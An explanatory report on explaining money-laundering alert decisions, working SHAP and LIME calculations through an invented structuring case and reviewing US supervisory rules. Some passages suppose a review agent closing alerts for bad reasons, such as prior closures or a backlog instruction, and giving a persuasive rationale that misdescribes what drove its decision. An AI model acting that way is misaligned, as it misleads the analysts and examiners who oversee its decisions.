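# Feature attributions and language-model rationales as explanations of money-laundering alert decisions

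## What has to be explained when a bank closes or escalates an alert

Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts and businesses until the money looks lawfully earned. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 (BSA) and its regulations require US banks to watch for it. A bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Banks must also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, even if nothing seems suspicious. Financial institutions filed about 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised.

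Monitoring software raises alerts, which are flags on a customer's activity that someone must review. The review ends in a disposition, which is a decision to close the alert, keep watching the customer, or escalate the matter for investigation and a possible SAR. Banks score alerts with machine-learning models, and some now hand the review to an agent, a language model that gathers evidence through software tools and then proposes or makes the disposition. Methods such as SHAP and LIME explain a scoring model's output by splitting the score into signed numbers, one for each input, while an agent writes its reasons in prose. Whether either explanation shows what drove the decision depends first on what the decision was and which person or software made it.

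### One alert, from first deposit to disposition

In an invented example, a small import firm has had its account for five months. In 12 days it makes nine cash deposits of $9,200 to $9,800 each, totaling $85,500, with no two on the same business day. Within 48 hours of the last deposit, it wires $80,000 to a foreign company it has never paid before.

Every deposit is just under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Two on the same day would have exceeded it, because the bank has to add up the day's cash. Splitting up cash to avoid the report is called structuring, which is illegal in itself.

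The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has stayed in place despite some pressure to change it. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that the Treasury might raise it but had left the change out of a related rule proposal. In September, FinCEN renewed an order requiring certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border*, 2026). The order is an exception to the ordinary threshold, which still applies elsewhere.

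A scoring model works from features that the bank's systems compute from the deposits, not from a bank statement as a person would read it. Here the features are nine cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in 30 days, an account age of five months, a wire worth about 94 percent of the cash within 48 hours of the last deposit, and a new foreign counterparty. The model combines the features into one number, and a number above the bank's cut-off raises an alert. People influence this stage only beforehand, by choosing the features, the training cases and the cut-off.

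A bank could catch this customer without machine learning. The US banking agencies publish a shared examination manual through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Its chapter *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes simple filters, such as one for cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000. The import firm would trip that filter too.

The reviewer, an analyst or an agent, then opens a case file that holds far more than the model's inputs: what the firm said about its business when it opened the account, its earlier alerts, perhaps an invoice behind the wire, and news searches on the foreign company. An agent fetches these by calling software tools, one query after another, and its choice of what to look up already affects the outcome. In the process that the FFIEC describes, the reviewer either closes the alert or sends the findings to a final decision maker, a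 person or committee with the authority to decide whether to file a SAR.

How much of this a person still does will vary. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that distinguishes two arrangements, as described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

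The difference is considerable for the import firm. With an analyst in the loop, the analyst reads the agent's proposal to close the alert and its written rationale, the free-text reason that goes into the case file. If the rationale persuades the analyst, it is one of the causes of the closure, even if it misdescribes how the agent arrived at the proposal. With an analyst on the loop, the alert may close before anyone has read the proposal or the rationale.

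If a reviewer finds the transaction suspicious, the bank has 30 calendar days to file a SAR, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to the FFIEC, this period begins when the review reaches that finding, not when software flags the transaction. If a reviewer closes an alert by mistake, the filing period does not begin, and nobody looks at the file again unless new activity raises another alert or a quality check selects it.

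### Three questions about the same alert

Someone who asks the bank to explain the import firm's alert may want to know why the score was high, why the reviewer chose this disposition, or whether the disposition was justified. These questions are easy to confuse because one document in the case file may have to answer all three.

The model calculates the score from the firm's feature values, so the correct explanation of the score depends on the model and those values, not on anything that happens in the review. Feature attributions are meant to explain only the score.

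The disposition has more inputs than the score. Suppose the agent finds an $80,000 invoice from the foreign company and a note that the firm sells to market traders who pay in cash, then closes the alert. It may have done so because of the invoice, the note, an earlier alert on the firm that an analyst closed, or a line in its instructions about clearing the backlog. A SHAP chart of the scoring model explains why the alert reached the queue, but it cannot show which of these inputs led the agent to close it, because none of them was a feature in that model. If the case file includes the score, the score may also have influenced the disposition.

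Whether a bank was justified in closing or escalating an alert depends on the facts and the legal standard for filing a suspicious activity report. A bank must file a report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve illegal activity or that the customer designed them to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. It must also file if the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

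In joint FAQs issued on 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies explained that deposits at or near $10,000 are not enough, on their own, to require a SAR. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid a currency transaction report. For the import firm, a teller's note that the owner had asked which amounts trigger paperwork would supply that reason. An $80,000 wire with no underlying trade would at least raise the question of lawful purpose.

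Purpose is not among the model's features, so an attribution chart with "cash deposits just under $10,000" at the top could accurately explain the score and still not be sufficient grounds for a report. FinCEN added that its answer does not restrict suitably tailored automated monitoring, so a bank may keep raising alerts on a pattern that would not by itself require a SAR.

A less obvious problem is that an agent can also close an alert correctly for a bad reason. Suppose the invoice is real and the trade lawful, but the agent never opens the invoice and closes the alert because an earlier one on the same firm was closed. The next month, it could use the same reasoning to close an alert on a firm with no trade at all. An examiner who checks only whether the first closure was acceptable will miss this flaw, which is the main reason to examine what drove a disposition as well as whether it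 was right.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the counterfactual test

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Suppose the scoring model learned from past cases in which new accounts often turned out to be suspicious, and the import firm's score is high mostly because its account is five months old. An explanation that ranks account age first is then faithful, even though an analyst may find it thin and a little unfair to new businesses.

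Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. For the same score, a sentence about nine deposits just under $10,000 and a fast wire abroad would convince almost any analyst because it fits a familiar laundering pattern, but it would be wrong about this model. The better an analyst knows the pattern, the more natural the wrong explanation will seem, and rereading it more carefully will not expose the mistake.

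A counterfactual test is another way to check faithfulness. The tester changes one part of the input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For example, the tester sets the firm's account age to five years, leaves everything else unchanged and recomputes the score. If age was the main cause, the score should fall a lot, so a score that barely changes is evidence against the explanation that put age first. For the agent, the tester removes the invoice from the case file and repeats the review. A rationale that bases the closure on the invoice implies that the agent would be less likely to close the alert without it.

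If the invoice and the note about cash-paying traders were each enough to close the alert, the test can miss that the agent used both, because removing either one changes nothing. Some changes to the file also produce an implausible customer, such as a firm that wires out $80,000 with no money coming in, and a model's behaviour on such a customer is poor evidence of its behaviour on real ones. An agent may also decide the same file differently on two runs, so the tester has to compare how often it closes the alert with and without the invoice. Passing the test doesn't show that closing the alert was justified. An agent can close the alert because of the invoice, give the invoice as its reason and reverse its decision when the invoice is removed, even if the invoice is forged.

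### What examiners review and what banks must record

Examiners, who inspect a bank's controls for a banking supervisor, review how the bank decides alerts rather than deciding them again. The FFIEC calls the decision to file a SAR "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus on the decision-making process, though they may review individual decisions to test it. If the bank followed its process and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise it unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

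Examiners may open fewer files at smaller banks. Since February 2026, the OCC has had streamlined procedures for banks with up to $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports that these procedures let examiners rely more heavily on satisfactory independent testing.

The records a bank must keep depend on whether it files a SAR. A bank that files one must keep a copy and the supporting documentation for five years and produce the documentation on request. The FFIEC defines supporting documentation as all documents or records that helped the bank determine that the activity required a SAR. That definition seems broad enough to include a feature attribution or an agent's rationale that an analyst relied on, though it mentions neither.

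For a closed alert, by contrast, FinCEN stated in its 2025 answers that banks are neither required nor expected to document their reason for not filing. The manual still contains an instruction to document the specific reason, but a notice at the start of the chapter refers examiners to those answers. If a bank chooses to record its reason, "a short, concise statement" is enough in most cases, though more complex investigations may warrant more.

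The record may therefore be thinnest for closed alerts, where mistakes are hardest to notice. A mistaken SAR at least reaches the authorities with a narrative that someone can question. Closing the import firm's alert might leave only one sentence, saying that the cash suits the business and an invoice is on file, and that sentence could be the same whether the agent weighed the invoice or ignored it. FinCEN wanted institutions to spend their effort on what is most useful to law enforcement. That is a reasonable aim when analysts write the records, but it is a weaker argument for keeping them short when software produces them at almost no cost.

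Guidance on the software itself is even looser. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which is the control of harm from faulty or misused models. The bulletin announcing the change, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026, number 2026-13), also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for BSA compliance. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

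That definition covers the import firm's scoring model but not a fixed filter for deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, which is a deterministic rule. The agent also falls outside it, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the scoring model, the guidance sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Under the examination manual, managers should be able to explain their filtering criteria and thresholds, but that explanation describes how the bank set up its system and would be the same for every customer.

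In the April bulletin, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it. In May, Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) still described it as a plan, and OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request from late August to mid-September.

The OCC issued its examiner framework on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title is the agency's new term for AI. A footnote describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, so it partly fills the gap left by the April guidance. Explainability is one factor a bank may weigh when classifying the risk of a use, and documentation and auditability form one of the framework's sixteen components. But Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new expectations for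 banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examiners.

A bank can meet all these requirements and still be unable to reconstruct a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of decision system by how much of the evidence needed for a reconstruction their records can supply. Rule engines can supply all of it, hybrids of rules and machine learning some, and classical machine-learning systems very little. The scheme breaks down for agents because the decision is spread over many steps, the evidence is fragmented and responsibility becomes unclear. The comparison is analytical and not based on a count of real case files, but the import firm's alert fits it well enough.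 The score put the alert in the queue, the agent chose what to look up and drafted the reason, and an analyst approved the closure. An examiner could not tell from a one-sentence record which of those steps determined the outcome.

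## How SHAP and LIME divide an alert score among its features

The score is the easiest to analyze of the steps that led to the import firm's disposition. A scoring model normally returns the same score for the same features, and a bank can rerun it on altered inputs as often as it likes. SHAP and LIME both rely on this. Each determines how the model would score many altered versions of one customer, then condenses the results into its signed numbers.

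This example illustrates the arithmetic with three of the firm's features: its near-threshold deposits (A), the share of its inflow sent out within 48 hours (B) and its account age (C). The model here depends mainly on the cash pattern, unlike the earlier hypothetical model, which gave the firm a high score for being new.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Many scoring models calculate in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log-odds. A log-odds value L converts back to a probability p by

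p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The model's output for the import firm is 0.6, which converts to 65 percent. With all three features treated as unknown, the output is −4.0, or 1.8 percent. SHAP divides the 4.6 difference in output among the three features.

Log-odds suit this job because gradient boosting, a common type of scoring model, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and for a yes-or-no prediction the total is usually in log-odds. But equal steps in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts. A step of 1.0 from −4.0 raises the probability from 1.8 to 4.7 percent, while the same step from −0.4 raises it from 40 to 65 percent. An analyst who sees a share of 1.0 therefore cannot convert it to percentage points without knowing the log-odds it is added to.

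What the 65 percent measures also depends on the labels used to train the model. According to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, banks train models on past internal escalations, filed reports or customers whom the bank later dropped, and none of these is a gold standard. A model trained on escalations predicts whether the bank's staff would escalate the import firm, not whether the firm launders money. Google Cloud's *Understand prediction outputs*, the documentation for a commercial scoring product, warns users not to read the product's risk scores directly as probabilities of money laundering.

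### Averaging over every order

This table gives the model's output for every combination of known features.

| Known features | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| A (deposits) | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| B (fast outflow) | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| C (account age) | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| A and B | 0.0 | 50% |
| A and C | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| B and C | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| A, B and C | 0.6 | 65% |

The effect of the deposits depends on which features the calculation has already revealed. If it reveals the deposits first, the output rises from −4.0 to −3.0, a step of 1.0. If it reveals them after the fast outflow, the output rises from −3.5 to 0.0, a step of 3.5. Neither number is a more correct measure of the deposits' effect, because the firm has all its features at once and the order exists only in the calculation.

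Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, settle this by averaging over all possible orders. Three features have six.

| Order of revealing | Step for A | Step for B | Step for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
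| Average | 2.42 | 1.82 | 0.37 |

Each row sums to 4.6, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this average. For a model with M features, the share of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one feature and 1/3 when S has two, so the deposits get

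φ(A) = 1.0/3 + 3.5/6 + 1.2/6 + 3.9/3 = 2.42

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the shares add up to the model's output for this customer. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if a bank changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, that feature's share does not fall. They prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

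One plausible method lacks consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) examines this unpublished method, which credits features only in the order in which a decision tree splits on them. For a tree that splits on deposits, then outflow, then age, the method would give the import firm the table's first row, with 1.0 for the deposits and 3.0 for the outflow. For a tree with the same outputs that splits on outflow first, it would give 3.5 for the deposits and 0.5 for the outflow. Lundberg and colleagues showed that under this method a feature's share can even shrink after a change that makes the model depend on it more.

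### How to read a share

When a feature's share is measured in log-odds, adding it to the score multiplies the odds. The deposits multiply the firm's odds by about 11, the fast outflow by 6 and the account age by 1.4, which together raise them about a hundredfold.

Much of this rise comes from the deposits and the outflow occurring together. On their own, the deposits add 1.0 and the outflow adds 0.5, but together they add 4.0, because the model scores cash just under the threshold much higher when the money leaves at once. SHAP divides this joint effect equally between the two features, but the chart does not show that it did so. Lundberg and colleagues' extension, SHAP interaction values, reports joint effects separately. For the import firm, it would assign 2.6 of the 4.6 to the pair of deposits and outflow, and about 1.0 to the deposits alone. A bank needs this extension if it wants to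 tell an analyst "structuring followed by a fast wire" rather than "structuring, and also a fast wire".

A feature's share also isn't the amount by which the score would fall without that feature. If a tester makes only the deposits unknown, the output drops from 0.6 to −3.3, a fall of 3.9, whereas the deposits' share is 2.42. Suppose the bank raises alerts at 60 percent. Making only the account age unknown lowers the probability from 65 to 50 percent, so the bank would not have raised the alert without this feature, even though it has by far the smallest share. The shares divide the score correctly by their own definition, but their formula does not include the cut-off that determines whether an alert is raised.

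### The baseline

The calculation so far has treated features as unknown, but a scoring model cannot run if a value such as account age is missing. The baseline is the value used in its place.

Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known features as the model's average output over customers with the same values for those features. With no features known, it is the average over everyone in the reference data, here −4.0. Because −4.0 is an average of log-odds, the corresponding 1.8 percent is not exactly the average probability. Estimating such averages is hard when few customers resemble the one under review, so many versions of SHAP assume that features are independent. They keep the import firm's known values, take the rest from randomly chosen reference customers and average the model's outputs.

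Using one fixed stand-in value for each feature takes less computation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. For example, having zero near-threshold deposits is normal for a customer, but an account age of zero means the account was opened today, which may itself raise the model's risk score.

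*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds four inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and returns 10. Against a baseline of zeros, the shares are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random points with inputs between 0 and 10, the starting value is 20.36 and the shares become −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. These negative shares correctly measure how far each input lies below the average of the random points, though the paper describes them as a poor reflection of how the model works.

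Shapley shares always compare a customer with a reference group, so *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the reference data to suit the comparison one wants to make. Suppose the bank wants to know why the import firm scores higher than other five-month-old accounts. The starting value is then −3.8 instead of −4.0. The deposits get 2.55, the fast outflow gets 1.85 and account age gets nothing, because the firm no longer differs from its reference group in age. The model and the score have not changed, but an analyst with this chart would conclude that the firm's newness was irrelevant, while an analyst with the original chart would see it as a minor cause.

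*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues that the training data are a natural default for comparison, but it also uses an algorithm to group similar cases and compares each case with one group. At a bank, such a group would resemble a customer peer group, such as small wholesalers that take cash. Against that group, the import firm's cash might look less unusual and its wire more unusual.

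Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further and argue that different ways of setting up the calculation give such different results that the uniqueness proof is meaningless. That seems a little too strong, since the proof still rules out other ways of dividing the score once v(S) is fixed. But the proof doesn't determine v(S), so a bank cannot cite it to defend its baseline. For an examiner to reproduce an attribution, the bank has to keep the baseline along with the model and the customer's feature values.

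### Computing shares for hundreds of features

Three features required eight model outputs. Each additional feature doubles the number, because every existing combination can occur with or without it. Ten features require 1,024 outputs and twenty require about a million. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 280 features for detecting money-mule accounts. The number of combinations for that many features has 85 digits.

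Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP avoids the problem for models made of decision trees. Suppose a tree first splits customers by whether they made more than four near-threshold deposits, and 2 percent of the training cases did. If the deposit count is known, the import firm goes down the "yes" branch. If it is unknown, the calculation follows both branches and weights the "yes" result by 2 percent and the "no" result by 98 percent. Repeating this at each split yields v(S) for any set of known features.

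Doing so separately for each set would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of all possible sets would reach each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each size of set because the Shapley weight depends on size. At each leaf, it converts the tallies into contributions for the features on the path to that leaf. Features on which the tree never splits need no work in that tree. For T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, the computing time grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × M × 2^M. Each feature's share for the whole model is the sum of its shares for the individual trees.

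This works only for sums of trees, which is another reason to explain log-odds. Converting the total to a probability is nonlinear, and Lundberg and colleagues note that Shapley values have no simple exact adjustment for that. They offer a second algorithm that compares the customer with one reference case at a time, follows both through the trees and averages the results. It can explain the probability, but its running time grows with the number of reference cases. They used 200 reference cases.

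TreeSHAP computes the formula exactly and gives the same results on every run, but those results still depend on the choice of baseline. By default, the branch weights come from the training data. If a bank has added suspicious cases to its training data because real ones are rare, the starting value will reflect that mixture rather than its actual customers.

For other kinds of model, a program can use permutation sampling, which draws some of the possible orders at random, reveals the features in each order and averages each feature's steps. If it drew only the first and fourth rows of the import firm's table, the deposits would get 2.45 and the outflow 1.75, close to the true shares. If it drew the first two rows, the deposits would get 1.0 and the outflow 3.1, which reverses their ranking. Both sets of shares still sum to 4.6, so checking the total cannot reveal the error. Real programs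 draw far more orders than this, but from a set much larger than six.

Lundberg and colleagues measured how much processor time precise shares require for a model of kidney disease with 333 features. To keep the random variation in the shares below 1 percent of the tenth-largest feature's effect, a sampling method would have needed almost two days for the basic shares in their experiments and more than three years for the interaction values.

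*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that programs often sample both the reference data used as the baseline and the combinations of features, so repeated runs on one model and one customer can differ for either reason. Retraining the model can also change the results, but the bank is then explaining a different model.

### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one for customers very similar to the one under review, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's outputs, not access to its internal structure.

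For the import firm, LIME would proceed as follows.

1. It creates many altered versions of the firm, for example by keeping some feature values and replacing others.
2. It runs the scoring model on each version and records the output.
3. It gives each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real firm.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few features.
5. It reports the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

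Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case to explain, f is the scoring model and G is the collection of simple models that LIME may choose from. L measures how badly a candidate g reproduces f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. In the usual version, L is the sum over all altered versions z of

π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

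and the closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight fades. Ω simply forbids models with more than K features. Since finding the best K features exactly is too hard, LIME first selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the chosen ones by ordinary least squares.

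With only three features, the eight combinations in the earlier table can stand in for the random versions. LIME normally explains a probability, but this example uses log-odds to allow a comparison with SHAP. If σ is set so that each replaced feature halves a version's weight, the fitted coefficients are 2.89 for the deposits, 2.26 for the outflow and 0.42 for account age. They rank the features in the same order as SHAP. However, LIME does not guarantee local accuracy, and here the coefficients sum to 5.57 instead of 4.6, while the linear model predicts 0.25 for the firm instead of 0.6. If the bank allows only two features, account age disappears from the explanation.

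The kernel width can change LIME's coefficients considerably. If each replaced feature cuts the weight to a quarter, the coefficients become 3.29, 2.63 and 0.49. As the kernel narrows, they approach 3.9, 3.2 and 0.6, the amounts by which the score falls when a tester makes one feature unknown and leaves the other two unchanged. So a LIME explanation with a narrow kernel is closer to a counterfactual test than a SHAP chart is, at least in this example.

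Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered versions and showing the result to the user. In a bank, that would mean showing the fit beside the coefficients, so that an analyst could discount an explanation that fits poorly.

### Why two LIME runs can disagree

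LIME usually draws its altered versions at random, so each run fits its linear model to different data. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because distant versions get little weight, but later tests found that its explanations can vary between runs. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a model of 500 decision trees on breast cancer data and explained one randomly chosen case 100 times. Each run used 1,000 altered versions and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed.

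Lasso makes the problem worse. In the form that Zhou and colleagues analyse, it adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with what the linear model has not yet explained. When two candidates are almost tied, a slightly different sample can reverse the choice, which then affects every later choice. Their remedy, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the best candidate's lead is larger than chance would produce. If it is not, the program estimates how many more versions it needs and starts again. The sampling also needs an upper limit, because two equally important features would otherwise make it continue indefinitely.

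Many scoring models run fast enough for LIME to use more samples. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a 1,000-tree model with 5,000 samples on a laptop in under three seconds. A bank could also fix the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. *Green LIME* (2025) mentions a fixed seed as the exception to LIME's instability. Fixing the seed lets an examiner reproduce the explanation in the case file, but the analyst still learns very little from which feature ranks fifth if another seed would have put a different one there.

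### KernelSHAP

LIME and SHAP are closer relatives than their origins suggest. Both explain an output as a starting value plus one number per feature, and Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one removes the complexity penalty and changes the weights. The result is KernelSHAP. It weights a version in which the set S of features keeps the customer's values by

π(S) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) )

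where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features keep their values, which forces the fitted model to match the output at both ends and so restores local accuracy. For the import firm, the other six combinations all get a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 2.42, 1.82 and 0.37, exactly as before.

With more features, the weights become very uneven. In a model with ten features, a version that keeps one or nine of them counts 70 times as much as a version that keeps five. These extreme versions show most directly what a feature does alone or what the model loses without it. KernelSHAP samples combinations when it cannot run them all. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model runs than the older method of sampling orders to reach similar accuracy. KernelSHAP works with any model, but unlike TreeSHAP it can give slightly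 different shares each time.

### Attributions on real alerts

SHAP is already common in finance. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 64 percent of the firms that used AI used SHAP. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32 percent of reported uses, so TreeSHAP would be available for many of those uses. The survey covered insurers and asset managers as well as banks, so the figures for money-laundering models alone may differ.

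Analysts rarely see the raw shares. The Dutch Banking Association gives an example alert with a score of 0.97 and three contributions: 80 percent from total cash paid in over three months, 15 percent from round amounts and 3 percent from cash taken out. Expressed the same way, the contributions to the import firm's alert would be 53 percent for deposits, 39 percent for fast outflow and 8 percent for account age. These are percentages of the score's rise above the baseline, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for probabilities.

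Some banks also combine related features into families, so that "standard deviation of cash deposits" becomes part of "abnormal cash patterns". This works because Shapley shares can be added together, though a large positive and a large negative share in one family may cancel out and make it look unimportant. Google Cloud's product also reports attributions by family. Its documentation gives an example with 0.8 for rapid movement of funds, 0.4 for card spending and −0.2 for outgoing wires. It suggests that an investigation might start with the rapid movement of funds and probably need not inspect the wires. Starting there is sensible, but skipping the wires is riskier. Their negative value means only that they lowered this model's score, and an investigator tracing rapid movement of funds may well need to know where the wires went.

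How much an attribution explains depends on how the model is used. The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes models that generate alerts from triage models, which score alerts that fixed rules have already raised. A triage model can close every alert that scores below a cut-off without human review. The score and the cut-off determine those closures, so an attribution of the score explains much of the decision. If an alert goes on to an analyst or an agent, as the import firm's did, the attribution explains only why it reached them.

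Bunq, a Dutch online bank, is one of the few banks with a published account of such a system. NVIDIA's *Digital Bank Debunks Financial Fraud With Generative AI* describes Bunq's monitoring as combining supervised learning, which uses past outcomes, with unsupervised learning, which looks for unusual behaviour without them. Deeploy, the software company that supplied the explanations, wrote the case study *Ensuring transparency & good governance in anti-money-laundering and other high-risk applications*, which the UK government's website published in December 2023. Bunq and Deeploy chose SHAP and turned its output into a list of the ten most important features with their weights. An analyst checks every flag, then either reports the case to the financial intelligence unit or clears it and records why it was a false alarm. The developers use this feedback to find where the model performs badly,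 for instance in one region. Analysts also examine a small sample of unusual transactions that the model did not flag.

Deeploy reports that more accurate models reduced the time spent on false alarms by about 80 percent, and that explanations reduced the time per case by almost 90 percent. Deeploy is a supplier, and it gives no comparison group or error rate for these figures. An analyst who trusts a top-ten list can finish sooner whether or not the list is right, so the time saved is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Deeploy also acknowledges that the explanations raised cloud costs and did not reach analysts immediately. Such delays would be surprising with TreeSHAP on a modest model and more likely with a sampling version, but Deeploy does not specify the version or the baseline in the case study.

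Such a list may not explain why a bank reported one transaction and not another. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and Bunq's supervisor, fined Bunq €2.6 million in May 2025 for poor follow-up of alerts between January 2021 and May 2022, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). Bunq appealed in November 2025. The conduct predates the case study by at least a year and a half, so the fine does not reflect on the SHAP lists. But DNB found, among other things, that Bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions and not others with similar characteristics. Two similar transactions would probably have had similar scores and similar top-ten lists. To explain the different outcomes, Bunq would have needed a record of what its analysts found and how they weighed it.

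## Where feature attributions misdescribe the scoring model

The import firm's near-threshold deposits have a share of 2.42, but removing them alone lowers the output by 3.9. The shares for the fast outflow (1.82) and account age (0.37) are also smaller than their removal effects (3.2 and 0.6). All six numbers are correct, but an analyst who reads a share as a removal effect will misunderstand the model.

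### Shares and removal effects

The gap comes from interactions, effects that features have only in combination. The firm's total rise of 4.6 above the baseline splits into these parts.

| Source of the rise | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Deposits alone | 1.0 |
| Fast outflow alone | 0.5 |
| Account age alone | 0.2 |
| Deposits with outflow | 2.5 |
| Deposits with age | 0.2 |
| Outflow with age | 0.0 |
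| All three together | 0.2 |

Making the deposits unknown removes every part that involves them: 1.0 + 2.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.9. SHAP gives the deposits all of their own part, half of each two-feature part and a third of the three-feature part, which comes to 2.42. (The SHAP interaction value of 2.6 for deposits and outflow consists of the 2.5 in this table and half of the three-feature part.)

The three removal effects can't serve as shares of 4.6 because they sum to 7.7, with each joint part counted in full for every feature involved. The shares also don't measure the effect of removing a feature. An analyst who subtracted the deposits' share, 2.42, from the firm's output would expect a probability of 14 percent without the deposits, but the model returns 3.6 percent.

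A bank can measure how much a list of shares leaves out. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes Shapley residuals, which can capture the feature interactions that a sum of shares cannot represent.

### Overlapping features

Suppose the bank replaces its outflow feature with two ratios, the share of incoming money that left the account over 7 days and the share that left over 30 days. Both are high for the import firm, and either one raises the output as much as the old feature did. Once one is known, the other adds nothing, so whichever ratio the calculation reveals first gets all the credit for the outflow. The average credit over all orders is 0.68 for each ratio, 2.85 for the deposits and 0.38 for account age.

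The firm's score has not changed, but its outflow now appears as two smaller bars instead of one. An unrelated feature with a share of 1.0 would now rank above both ratios, though it would have ranked below the original outflow feature. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes this dilution and warns that less important features can move up the ranking just because they have no near-duplicate.

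The two ratios' shares add up to 1.37, not the original 1.82. The deposits' share rises by the difference because either ratio can now combine with the deposits to form the suspicious pattern, so the deposits complete it more often. To recover 1.82, the program has to treat the two ratios as one feature before it calculates the shares. A bank that groups features into families only for display will understate this family's share. A removal test understates the ratios even more, since making either one unknown does not change the score while the other remains.

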